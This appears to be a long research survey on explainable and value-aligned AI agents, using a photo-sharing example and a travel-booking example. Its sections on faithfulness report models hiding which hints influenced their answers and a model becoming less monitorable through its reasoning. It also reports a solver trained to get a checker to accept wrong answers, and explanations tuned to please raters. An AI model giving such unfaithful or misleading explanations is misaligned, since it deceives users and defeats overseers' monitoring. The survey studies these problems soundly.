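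Some of the lost performance comes from copying a trained policy into a decision tree. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that avoids this loss by training the tree itself. This is difficult because learning programs improve a policy through many tiny adjustments, and a tiny adjustment to a yes-or-no question usually leaves the answer unchanged. SYMPOL uses definite answers when the agent acts, but treats them as gradual when calculating how to adjust the tree. Its trees had about 50 nodes on average, compared with 1,000 for a well-known copying method. Marton and colleagues report that SYMPOL did about as well as unrestricted models on most tasks, and better on tasks whose inputs were categories.

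Such comparisons are only fair if researchers put similar effort into both sides. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), which also evaluates SYMPOL, reports 60 tuning trials each for the trees and the neural networks. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) revisits earlier claims that policies written as short programs handle unfamiliar situations better than neural networks, and finds that in some cases the difference came from factors researchers had failed to control. It also notes that networks tend to optimise the reward more fully, which makes them more sensitive to how the designer wrote it. If the reward is slightly wrong, a policy that scores a little lower may be no worse in practice.

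Designers can also use language models to find readable policies. In *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025), a language model writes programs and improves them after analysing how they behave. The resulting policies performed about as well as neural networks trained with PPO, a standard method. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) compares three searches of this kind on LunarLander. Designers who already have a decision tree can use the method in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) to measure how much performance they lose by simplifying it. The method cuts branches step by step and records the agent's performance after each cut.

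Language models can lose accuracy when they have to be readable. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes a model that learned to solve grade-school maths problems while a second model checked its solutions. The solver sometimes had to be helpful and sometimes had to get the checker to accept a wrong answer, so the checker learned to tell good solutions from bad ones. When the solver was trained only for correct answers, it became highly accurate, but its solutions were hard to follow. Training it with the checker kept the solutions readable but made it less accurate than that, though still more accurate than before training. The paper calls this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

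The legibility tax may come from asking one model both to solve a problem and to make its solution easy to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check. This made the solutions more readable without reducing accuracy, though the researchers haven't yet measured the improvement with human readers. The paper also suggests that the original tax may have arisen partly because the solver had no chance to reason before writing its solution. But when a second model rewrites the solution, the clearer version may not match how the first model reached its answer.

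An agent need not give up performance to be explainable if the best available agent already decides by weighing explicit reasons. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, argues that an explanation should show why an agent acted, not just offer a plausible story made up afterwards. The agent should therefore decide transparently and store the options it considers, along with its reasons, as it goes. ELVIRA comes close to this, because the critical questions that select a setting also supply the reasons against the others, so explaining the choice doesn't make it worse. But a learned model that recognised embarrassing photos might choose better than ELVIRA, and in that case a designer who rejected it for being opaque would give up performance.

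Transparency can also require more effort from the designer. Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023), in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, loosely rank designs by how hard they are to build. Opaque agents are the easiest, followed by opaque agents with explanations added afterwards. Agents whose learning process people understand formally are harder. The hardest are agents that can break each major decision into steps a person can follow.

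### Acting as people expect

An agent has less to explain if it does what people expect. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, consider a robot whose supervisor has an inaccurate picture of its situation or abilities. The robot can follow a plan close to the one the supervisor expects, which they call an explicable plan. Or it can follow the plan it thinks best and tell the supervisor the facts that make it best. Their method combines the two by minimising

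|E| + α × (C − C*),

where |E| is the number of facts the robot has to explain, C is the cost of its plan and C* is the cost of its cheapest plan. The explanation must be enough for the supervisor to see the chosen plan as the best one. The number α is how many facts the robot would explain to save one unit of cost.

Suppose the optimal plan has a cost of 10 but takes four facts to explain, while the plan the supervisor expects has a cost of 12 and needs no explanation. The optimal plan scores 4 and the expected plan scores 2α, so the robot should follow the expected plan if α is below 2, and follow the optimal plan and explain it if α is above 2. When α is 1, this is the same as comparing a total of 10 + 4 = 14 with a total of 12.

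If there were also a plan that cost 11 and required a one-fact explanation, it would score 1 + α and be the best choice when α is between 1 and 3. If the explanation needed three facts, the plan would not be chosen at any value of α, because the method uses a weighted sum, which can miss compromises just as a weighted sum of utility and values can.

To find these plans, the program starts with the supervisor's picture and corrects it one fact at a time. For each partly corrected picture, it works out which plan the supervisor would then expect. The designer can reuse the results for any value of α, but the search is slow. In tests on two standard planning problems, it took between 1 and 45 seconds when the two pictures differed in two facts, and between 53 seconds and 93 minutes when they differed in ten.

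In the main example, a robot is in a damaged building and its commander is outside with an old map. Rubble blocks the route the commander expects. The robot can clear a different passage, which is slow but only requires it to explain that the expected route is blocked. It can also take a quicker route through collapsed walls, but then it has to explain three facts. Even the plan closest to the commander's expectations needs some explanation, because the expected plan is impossible.

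In a study, 27 people played the commander. They had to judge whether the robot's plan was the best one, and could ask for an explanation. The plans had these averages:

| Plan | Cost | Facts explained |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's best plan | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced plan | 8.5 | 1 |
| Plan the person expects | 16 | None |

Following people's expectations nearly tripled the cost. Based on these averages, the balanced plan has the lowest score only if α is between about 0.13 and 0.5. A robot that would explain more than half a fact to save one unit of cost should choose its best plan and explain it. These thresholds are rough estimates because the averages come from different sets of maps.

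The extra plan cost also reduced requests for explanations less than might be expected. Participants asked for an explanation about as often for balanced plans as for the robot's best plans, since both looked wrong on the old map. They asked less often when the plan was the expected one, but still about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which made people cautious, and to the effort of checking a plan. Participants lost 5 points for asking for an explanation and 20 for a wrong judgement. The formula used to choose plans counts the costs to the robot but not the effort that plans and explanations require of the person.

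*Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) notes that explicable behaviour may be especially inefficient if the observer is wrong about the agent's goal. If the observer's picture is accurate, the agent loses nothing by doing what is expected, because the expected plan is the best one. The agent therefore has a reason to explain more at first, since what the observer learns early can make later plans unsurprising. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning with people in mind, extends the same balance to other aims, such as making behaviour predictable.

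Alice's agent could face this choice too. EXPRI's compromise takes some explaining because it sets conditions on links and closeness. "Common friends" needs almost no explanation, so an agent that gave weight to explainability might recommend it even if it scored slightly lower.

### How much explanation can a user take in?

Alice can learn more about her agent from a fuller explanation, but only if she has the time and attention to read it. Researchers measure this demand as workload, the mental effort a task requires compared with what the person has available. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) report that some studies found explanations increased workload, some found they reduced it by giving people information they needed, and others found little effect.

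Sanneman and colleagues look for explanations that group similar cases together. Suppose Alice's agent has scored eight friends by how much she would like each of them to see her photos: 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1. It could explain these scores in several ways:

| Explanation | Complexity in bits | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| A separate score for each friend | 3 | 0 |
| Two groups, with averages of 4.75 and 1.25 | 1 | 0.375 |
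| One average of 3 for everyone | 0 | 1.75 |

One bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Picking out one of eight friends takes three such questions, while picking out one of two groups of four takes only one. The two groups remove most of the error with a third of the complexity, so they may be the best explanation for someone in a hurry.

The method finds such groups automatically by maximising

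I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z),

where X is the original case, Z is its group and Y is its score. The first term measures how much the group tells the user about the score, and the second how much detail the user has to take in. A larger β gives simpler explanations.

Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities matter to people, using one task about moving around a grid and another about collecting coloured samples. In both tasks, people reported more workload when the explanation was more complex, and they understood the agent's rewards less well when it was less accurate. Accuracy also affected how well people understood how the agent should behave in the grid task, but not in the colour task. The colour task had more complicated pictures, so part of the difficulty may lie in how an agent displays its explanation.

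*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) compared a wider range of explanations while varying how many features the agent's reward had and how many tasks people had to do at once. The results again suggested that complete information about the reward increases workload. Grouping the features looked promising, but the groups had to suit the task, the situation and the user. Alice might want two groups when posting from a party and all eight scores when setting up her agent at home. An explanation can even reduce the attention she needs, for example if one sentence from the agent saves her from comparing four audiences herself.

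### Simple explanations that are sometimes wrong

Leaving out details can also make an explanation less reliable. In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) point out that the most reliable explanation of an agent would be a detailed breakdown of its code, while the easiest to understand might be a simplified, possibly misleading description. They let the listener choose how much reliability to give up.

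Their method, like the one Montese starts from, uses recorded behaviour to estimate how likely an opaque agent is to achieve each goal a person has suggested. The listener sets a threshold C between 0 and 1. The program offers a goal as the reason for an action only if the probability of achieving it is at least C and the action raises that probability.

Suppose an agent spends equal time in three situations, where its chances of achieving a goal are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The threshold then has these effects:

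| Threshold | Situations in which the agent seems to have the goal | How often it then achieves the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 of 3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 1 of 3 | 90% |

A low threshold gives the listener a reason for almost everything, but the reasons are often wrong. Raising it makes them more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on pairs of agents that cook and deliver soup in a video game. In one situation, an agent holding a dish stood in front of a finished pot and had a 50.5% chance of going on to serve the soup. With a threshold of 0.5, the program reported that the agent intended to serve. With a threshold of 0.51, it would have reported no intention. The reported intention was wrong almost as often as it was right, because in the other half of cases the agent gave up serving. It did so because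 its partner had often picked up a dish too and would get stuck unless the partner could serve the soup. The partner's situation was therefore a more useful explanation than the agent's intention to serve.

The study had no human participants. It measures interpretability by how often the method can offer a goal, which doesn't show whether anyone understands the explanation. In another kitchen, an agent spent 80% of its time waiting for its partner to pass it onions. The method found no intention behind this, though a person watching would probably understand it at once. According to the study, adding more goals to the list can explain more behaviour without making the explanations less reliable. So some of the conflict comes from having too few goals on the list.

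### Other people's privacy

ELVIRA's explanations to Alice include what the others wanted, so Bob can't ask for a small audience without her finding out. *PACCART* requires agents to conceal information as well as be explainable, to help different kinds of users equally well, and to be able to work in teams. Exanna chooses which reasons to share after making a decision, whereas PACCART limits what agents reveal while they are deciding.

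Two PACCART agents settle a conflict by taking turns to add arguments for or against sharing. The first agent that can't continue, or isn't willing to, loses. Every argument reveals something about its user, so the agent controls what it reveals in three ways:

- Scope is how many useful arguments it adds in one turn. An agent with a small scope might add only its shortest argument.
- Division is how finely it sorts its information into levels, from what its user least minds revealing to what she most wants to hide.
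- Dedication is how likely it is to move on to the next level when it runs out of arguments at the current one.

Suppose Alice's agent has a 75% chance of moving on to the next level each time. With four levels, it must move on three times to reach the most private one, so its chance of getting there is 0.75³, or about 42%. If it sorts the same information into ten levels, the chance falls to 0.75⁹, or about 7.5%. The agent uses finer levels for a user who knows a lot about privacy, and is less willing to move on if the user is highly motivated to protect her privacy.

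The designers simulated 80 combinations of these settings in 200 artificial disputes. Agents with a smaller scope hid more information and won more often. Finer levels or lower dedication also helped agents hide more, but made them lose more disputes. An agent that never went past its first level won far fewer disputes than one with a 25% chance of moving on, and hid little more information.

In a second simulation, the agents' opponents had the mix of privacy attitudes that an earlier study found among real users. An agent that wasn't adapted to its user won 18.5% of disputes and concealed 66% of its information. The average of those two figures is about 42%, while every adapted agent averaged between 60% and 70%. The designers concluded that PACCART treats different users fairly, but this average gives concealing information the same weight as winning disputes. The agents for the most privacy-conscious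 users concealed the most and won the least. If Alice's agent keeps her reasons secret and loses, the photo she was worried about may be shared with everyone, which could be a greater loss of privacy than revealing her reasons.

The designers also surveyed 105 people about how much they would trust such an agent, from 1 (strongly distrust) to 5 (strongly trust).

| Version described | Average trust |
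|---|---|
| Basic agent | 2.86 |
| Basic agent with concealment | 2.94 |
| Basic agent with equal treatment of users | 3.17 |
| Agent with all four features | 3.47 |
| Basic agent, rated again at the end | 2.36 |

Participants trusted the complete agent significantly more than the basic one, but concealment alone made little difference. They also judged descriptions instead of using the agent, and saw the versions in a fixed order. The drop in the final row suggests that hearing about the extra features made the basic agent look worse, so some of the difference in trust may come from the comparison itself. The increase in trust wasn't statistically significant among the eight participants with the strongest views on privacy, for whom concealment should matter most.

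PACCART can explain itself by telling Alice how many disputes it has won and how much it has concealed, by pointing out weaknesses in her arguments, or by drawing a diagram of a finished dispute. None of these explanations needs to reveal what Bob's agent withheld, because Alice's agent never received it. But they are less complete as a result. If Bob's agent gives up, Alice can't tell whether Bob had no further arguments or had one he preferred to keep private. She could be told his reasons if Bob were happy to share them, and an agent could ask him before it explains the decision.

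## Do the reasons an agent states match what drove its decision?

An agent can give only true reasons and still mislead its user about why it made a decision. EXPRI records what it weighed, so anyone who can see the record can find what an explanation leaves out. Language models offer no such record, because their decisions and explanations are both generated text, and tests show that this text often omits things that influenced the answer. An unfaithful explanation can still be useful, but mainly when the user can check its claims.

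### What EXPRI leaves out

In EXPRI's sample conversation, the agent justifies the compromise by reminding Alice that openness to change is her most important value. The compromise promotes that value, but the agent doesn't mention that accepting it would also demote self-enhancement, her second value, and give her a utility of 14.5 instead of the 22.5 from her own setting.

The omission is large by the agent's own scoring. The compromise scores 58 for Alice. If it had demoted openness to change, with everything else the same, it would have scored −58, a difference of 116. If it had instead promoted self-enhancement, it would have scored 145, a difference of 87. The effect on self-enhancement, which the agent left out, therefore had three quarters as much influence on her score as the effect on openness to change, which it gave as its reason.

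Explanations can go wrong in several ways:

- A false explanation cites something that played no part in the decision, even if what it says about the chosen option is true.
- An incomplete explanation leaves out something that did play a part. Every short explanation does this, so the omission matters most when the missing fact might have changed the listener's mind.
- A persuasive explanation is one that the agent or its designer chose for its effect on the listener. It can be true or false, and complete or incomplete.

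EXPRI's explanation is incomplete and somewhat persuasive. Its designers had the agent mention openness to change because Alice cares about it, and they note that the same reminder might work less well on another user. The agent's record also includes the loss of self-enhancement, so the agent could tell Alice what she would give up by compromising, but only if she thought to ask.

### Does written reasoning disclose what influenced an answer?

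Suppose Alice asks a language model who should see the photo. The model might write out some reasoning, known as a chain of thought, then a recommendation and a short justification. It generates all three the same way, with no separate table of options and scores to check them against.

Researchers can't easily inspect how a model produces an answer, so they test whether its stated reasoning is faithful by looking for inconsistencies in its behavior. For example, a model might give the same answer to two questions that logically require opposite answers, and justify it differently each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary questions, although models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others.

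Many researchers instead ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that favours a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they count the hint as having influenced it and check whether the reasoning acknowledges this. The faithfulness rate is the share of switches where it does, so a model that switches on 30 of 100 questions and acknowledges the hint's influence on 12 of those 30 has a rate of 40%.

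Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models with six kinds of hint. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so the detail in an explanation was not evidence of its honesty.

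Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not consistently more faithful. The rates varied greatly with the kind of hint and the method of deciding what counted as an acknowledgement. In one method, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning had depended on the hint. The other method searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

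| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

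The two methods disagree most about the professor. A likely reason is that models often mentioned him without admitting that his opinion had determined their choice. Alice needs to know whether an influence affected the recommendation, which she can't learn from a mention alone. If she tells a model that she would love a wide audience, and the model then recommends a wide one "because everyone looks happy in the photo", her own remark may have been the real reason.

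These figures are hard to compare across studies. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, nearly twice the rate in Anthropic's study. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed between the studies. The percentages are therefore better evidence that models fail to mention some influences on their answers than of how often they do.

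Users who read only a model's final answer may also see less than the researchers did. In a rougher keyword count, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but the prompts told the models to select exactly one option, so many of the answers may have been too short to mention anything else.

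Newer models don't necessarily disclose more. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that observers are less able to detect problem behaviour by reading its reasoning. This finding comes largely from adversarial tests. OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol in its alignment evaluations, so a model's behaviour can improve while its reasoning becomes a poorer guide to that behaviour. OpenAI says auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

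According to Fortune (2026), several outside AI safety experts were alarmed that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that could make written reasoning less informative. They were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people can't follow a model's reasoning steps at all.

### Do models act on the values they profess?

An explanation that appeals to a value explains little if the value doesn't guide what the model does. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested whether models act on the values they state, using 56 values in 132 scenarios that each combined a country with a topic such as work or religion. They asked each of seven models whether it agreed with each value, then had it choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The choice contradicted the stated view in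 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model.

Shen and colleagues describe the gap as substantial, partly because the models did badly on a stricter score that ranges from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 0.18 and GPT-4o mini about 0.56. But this score focuses on the values that a model rejects, which were a minority. The two models' choices contradicted their statements at similar rates, 19% and 15%. Both rates are well below the 37.5% expected from a model that endorsed 75% of the values and chose the matching action 75% of the time regardless of what it had endorsed.

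Some of the contradictions are also debatable. In one example, a model rejected "social power" in the context of work in India, then chose an action in which someone makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. The researchers count this choice as endorsing social power, but the action could equally describe an ordinary manager. As with ELVIRA's table of values and settings, the result depends on someone judging which actions express which values.

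People are inconsistent too. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 people a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, followed by dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, in which each option expressed a different value. They then measured how closely the importance respondents gave each value in the questionnaire matched how often they chose it, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The average was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. The human figure is a further reason to doubt that ELVIRA could predict Alice's choices from a questionnaire alone.

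The models' choices in the dilemmas also followed almost identical patterns, with correlations of at least 0.99 between any two models, while people varied widely. If Alice and Bob each had a personal agent that relied on a model's default values, they would probably get similar advice however different their own values were. Telling a model whose values to follow helps only partly. Models picked the option that expressed a named value with an average accuracy of 88.7%, but did somewhat worse when Huang and colleagues told them to answer as a person who held that value.

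The gap between the values a model states and those its choices imply depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the order in which 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the order implied by their choices in dilemmas. The two orders often matched poorly when the models had to pick a side every time. The match improved a lot when the models could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions and the researchers left out those answers. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

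A low correlation may therefore mean that a model has no firm priorities, rather than that it misreports them. But if the model could just as easily have chosen otherwise, justifying the choice with "because privacy matters more" makes it sound more principled than it was. Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values in its instructions. This didn't reliably make its choices match the ranking, and sometimes made them less consistent with it. Putting Alice's ranking in a prompt may not work reliably either.

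### Does reasoning about values close the gap?

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested whether models follow their stated values more closely when they have to think about them first. For each request for personal advice, a model stated which of Schwartz's ten values the advice should encourage or discourage. It then gave advice twice, once directly and once after four steps of written reasoning. Another model identified the values in the advice. The table shows how well these matched the stated values in 500 scenarios. A perfect match scores 1, and random labels would score about 0.3.

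| Model | Advice given directly | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning slightly worsened the match between stated reasons and what drove the decision in three of the four models. Those three are small or old by current standards. The fourth, Gemini 3 Flash, improved, so the result may not hold for models that developers have since trained to reason.

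Values such as power, achievement and stimulation often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice, while security and universalism more often appeared in both. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a model can consider a value and reasonably decide against it. But if the value did affect the advice, leaving it out makes the explanation incomplete, much like EXPRI's, which also left out a self-interested value. Alice, for example, would be told about her friends' security but not about her own wish for attention.

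The gap also appears when models act instead of giving advice. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with their behaviour in matching agent tasks, and found that the same model could show very different values in each. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), agents using websites responded to descriptions of a user's values, but prominent page elements still swayed them. An agent could recommend a sharing setting because the platform displays it first, then attribute the choice to Alice's benevolence. That explanation would be false even if the setting happened to suit her values.

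### Why rewarding pleasing explanations can backfire

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their responses. Suppose a model recommends the "common friends" setting for Alice's photo mainly because it is the platform's default. Users rate that explanation 2 out of 5, but they give a 5 to the explanation that the setting respects everyone's privacy. Training on these ratings makes the model more likely to produce the privacy explanation, even though it still chooses the setting mainly because it is the default.

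The model could also earn the higher rating honestly, by learning to choose settings that respect people's privacy. But that requires changing how it decides, while the other route requires changing only its wording. Raters can't tell the two apart, because they see the text and not the process that led to the decision. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites an earlier study in which users who saw only one response at a time found those with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

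We lack direct evidence that this kind of training makes explanations less faithful. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that training models to give socially acceptable responses could explain why self-interested values disappeared from the advice, but they didn't test this. Young reports that in Anthropic's study, models rewarded for answers that exploited a hint mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Because that training rewarded answers rather than pleasing explanations, the result shows only that a model can learn to use a hint without learning to disclose it.

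ELVIRA is less exposed to this problem because users' ratings could change its templates but not the scores behind its recommendations. But a designer who kept whichever template users liked best might gradually remove the reasons users don't want to hear.

It would be better to train the model to give explanations that help people predict what it will do. If its explanation is that it chose a small audience for Bob's sake, its recommendation should change when Bob says he doesn't mind a large one. If it recommends the same audience but gives a new reason, the first explanation was probably false. Developers can run such checks automatically, and the results don't depend on whether anyone likes the explanation.

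### Can an imperfect explanation still help users catch errors?

An explanation can arguably be useful without being faithful. If an agent tells Alice that Bob wants only close friends to see the photo, and she knows that he has changed his mind, she can reject the recommendation whether or not Bob's wishes drove it. For this purpose, the explanation only needs to contain claims she can check. But a fluent explanation could also make bad advice sound reasonable, which would increase over-reliance, meaning the acceptance of wrong advice.

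Recent experiments support both sides. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people two kinds of problem. In the first, 27 participants solved visual puzzles by working out the missing part of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then an explanation of it.

| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
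|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

On the first kind of problem, the explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. The second kind consisted of verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and the AI answered 60% of them correctly. Participants who saw only its answers corrected 27.5% of its mistakes and accepted 62.5% of its right answers. Those who also saw explanations written by a language model corrected 47.5% of its mistakes and accepted 89.2% of its right answers. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, higher than the AI's own.

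This is the best evidence here that explanations can help people catch errors, but each group had only 20 people. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of mistakes, which looks like an error. The difference between the tasks makes sense, because a reader can compare a written argument with a written question line by line but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture.

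Explanations are less helpful when people can't check them. Palod and colleagues gave high school graduates difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems that most of them could follow but not solve. Each participant judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and saw one of five kinds of explanation.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
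| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Full written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

An argument for the answer made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong. Arguments on both sides led people to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that this was the only kind of explanation that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the evidence for that is weak. People who saw the full reasoning judged just as many answers correctly overall, and with 25 participants in each group, a six-point difference in the wrong answers accepted could easily be due to chance.

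The paper also states that one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in its own figures, this share was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%. One-sided explanations led people to accept slightly more wrong answers, but they increased the number of right answers accepted by more.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not significantly change the rate at which they overrode wrong advice (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them). According to the paper, these results should not be taken to show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. If an adviser is usually right, making people more trusting will improve their average results without protecting them any better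 when the adviser is wrong.

Links to evidence might help users more than arguments do, because users can check them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that explanations with links to sources have reduced over-reliance in some studies, although few people open the links. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people considered explanations helpful particularly when the AI was correct or very confident. Explanations may therefore help users least when the AI is wrong and they need to doubt its advice.

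ELVIRA's user studies can't show whether its explanations cause over-reliance, because they measured how readily people accepted recommendations and how satisfied they were. Researchers could test this by having the agent deliberately make some bad recommendations, for instance by giving it the wrong value order for a participant, and checking whether explanations help people notice. A photo conflict has no single correct answer, but participants could say what they would choose after learning of the mistake.

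Alice is in a better position than the students with their physics problems, because some of her agent's claims are about her own values. She knows whether openness to change matters most to her and how much she minds not getting her own way. The agent could therefore give her the strongest reason against its recommendation as well as the reason for it: "This lets you compromise with your friends, but you won't get your own way, which you ranked second." EXPRI already records both reasons.

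## How can a designer choose among the requirements?

A designer can start with the requirements that allow no exceptions and treat the rest as matters of degree. The designer then decides whether the agent recommends or acts, where its weights come from, who may change them and how to test the result. When there are only a few options and the user can understand how they differ, a limit combined with a short list often works better than a single score, because the user can see what she would give up with each choice.

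Suppose Alice has to travel to another city and cares about emissions. Her travel assistant finds three ways to get there, with these invented figures:

| Trip | Price | Time | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | €120 | 2 hours | 250 kg |
| Train | €180 | 7 hours | 30 kg |
| Coach | €60 | 14 hours | 40 kg |

The flight is the fastest, the coach is the cheapest and the train emits the least, so none dominates another. Price and time are part of Alice's narrow utility. Emissions represent a moral concern, since she gains almost nothing herself by avoiding them. Emissions are easier to work with than ELVIRA's value scores because they have a familiar unit and a true zero.

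### Which requirements allow no exceptions?

Alice's concern about emissions could be a limit or a matter of degree. One way to find out is to ask what would change her mind. If she would fly once the train cost €1,000, her concern is a matter of degree, however strong it is. If no price would persuade her to fly, the assistant should treat it as a limit.

A limit of 100 kg per trip rules out the flight but leaves the train and the coach. The assistant would then book the coach if it looked for the lowest price, and the train if it looked for the shortest journey. The limit still makes the choice easier. The train costs €120 more than the coach and saves seven hours, so Alice mainly has to decide whether saving an hour is worth about €17 to her. A limit of 35 kg would leave only the train, and a limit of 25 kg would rule out all three options.

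The designer has to decide what period a limit covers. Hayes and colleagues describe one commuter who only needs to be punctual on average, and another who needs to be punctual every day because her employer fines lateness. A kilogram of emissions does the same harm whichever trip produces it, so a yearly allowance probably fits Alice's concern better than a limit on each trip. With an allowance of 600 kg a year, she could fly twice and take the train three times.

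Explainability can also have a fixed part and a variable part. The assistant should always record which trips it compared and what rule it used, but it can vary how much of that record it shows Alice.

### Does the agent recommend or act?

If the assistant only recommends, Alice can correct a bad weight by ignoring the recommendation. The assistant can leave part of the decision to her, and she gets the explanation while she can still act on it. If the assistant books the trip itself, it needs a rule that picks one option in every case, and a mistake may cost her the fare.

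A designer can divide the work according to how easily Alice could undo each action. The assistant might reserve a refundable seat by itself but ask before buying a ticket she can't return. An agent that posts photos can undo less, because making a photo private again doesn't help if people have already seen it. It could start with the smallest audience anyone asked for and widen it only after everyone agrees.

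### When is one score enough?

Hayes and colleagues recommend starting from the user's preferences. The designer first collects as much information as possible about them and decides what kinds of policy are acceptable, for example whether the agent may choose at random. These answers determine whether the agent needs one policy or a set of them. The designer then chooses an algorithm and, if there is a set, a way for the user to pick from it.

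One policy is enough in two of the six situations they describe, where the agent either knows the user's preferences from the start or can ask about them while it is still learning. The other four require a set of policies. The user may reveal her preferences only after the agent has finished learning, or may find them hard to state and have to choose from examples. Her preferences may also change over time, or she may want to review her choice before the agent carries it out.

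Alice's employer might know its preferences from the start. If it pays her fare, values an hour of her time at €20 and pays a charge of €0.10 per kilogram, it can add up the three costs and book whichever trip has the lowest total. The same sum gives different answers at other prices:

| Price of an hour | Price of a kilogram | Flight | Train | Coach | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | €0.10 | 165 | 253 | 204 | Flight |
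| €10 | €1 | 390 | 280 | 240 | Coach |
| €20 | €0.10 | 185 | 323 | 344 | Flight |
| €20 | €1 | 410 | 350 | 380 | Train |

In this table, whether Alice flies depends on the price she puts on a kilogram of emissions. If she doesn't fly, how she travels depends on the price she puts on an hour. Few people know either price, and Alice's past trips may not reveal hers if the train was usually both the cleanest and the fastest option. Her prices may also vary. Hayes and colleagues point out that travellers may want a different balance when they have an important meeting or are travelling with someone.

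The assistant doesn't need exact prices if the same trip is best throughout a plausible range. At €1 per kilogram, the coach is best if Alice values an hour at less than about €16, the flight is best above €32, and the train is best in between. If the assistant knows only that an hour is worth between €20 and €30 to her, it can safely choose the train, but if the range is €10 to €30, it should ask, because the coach could be the better choice.

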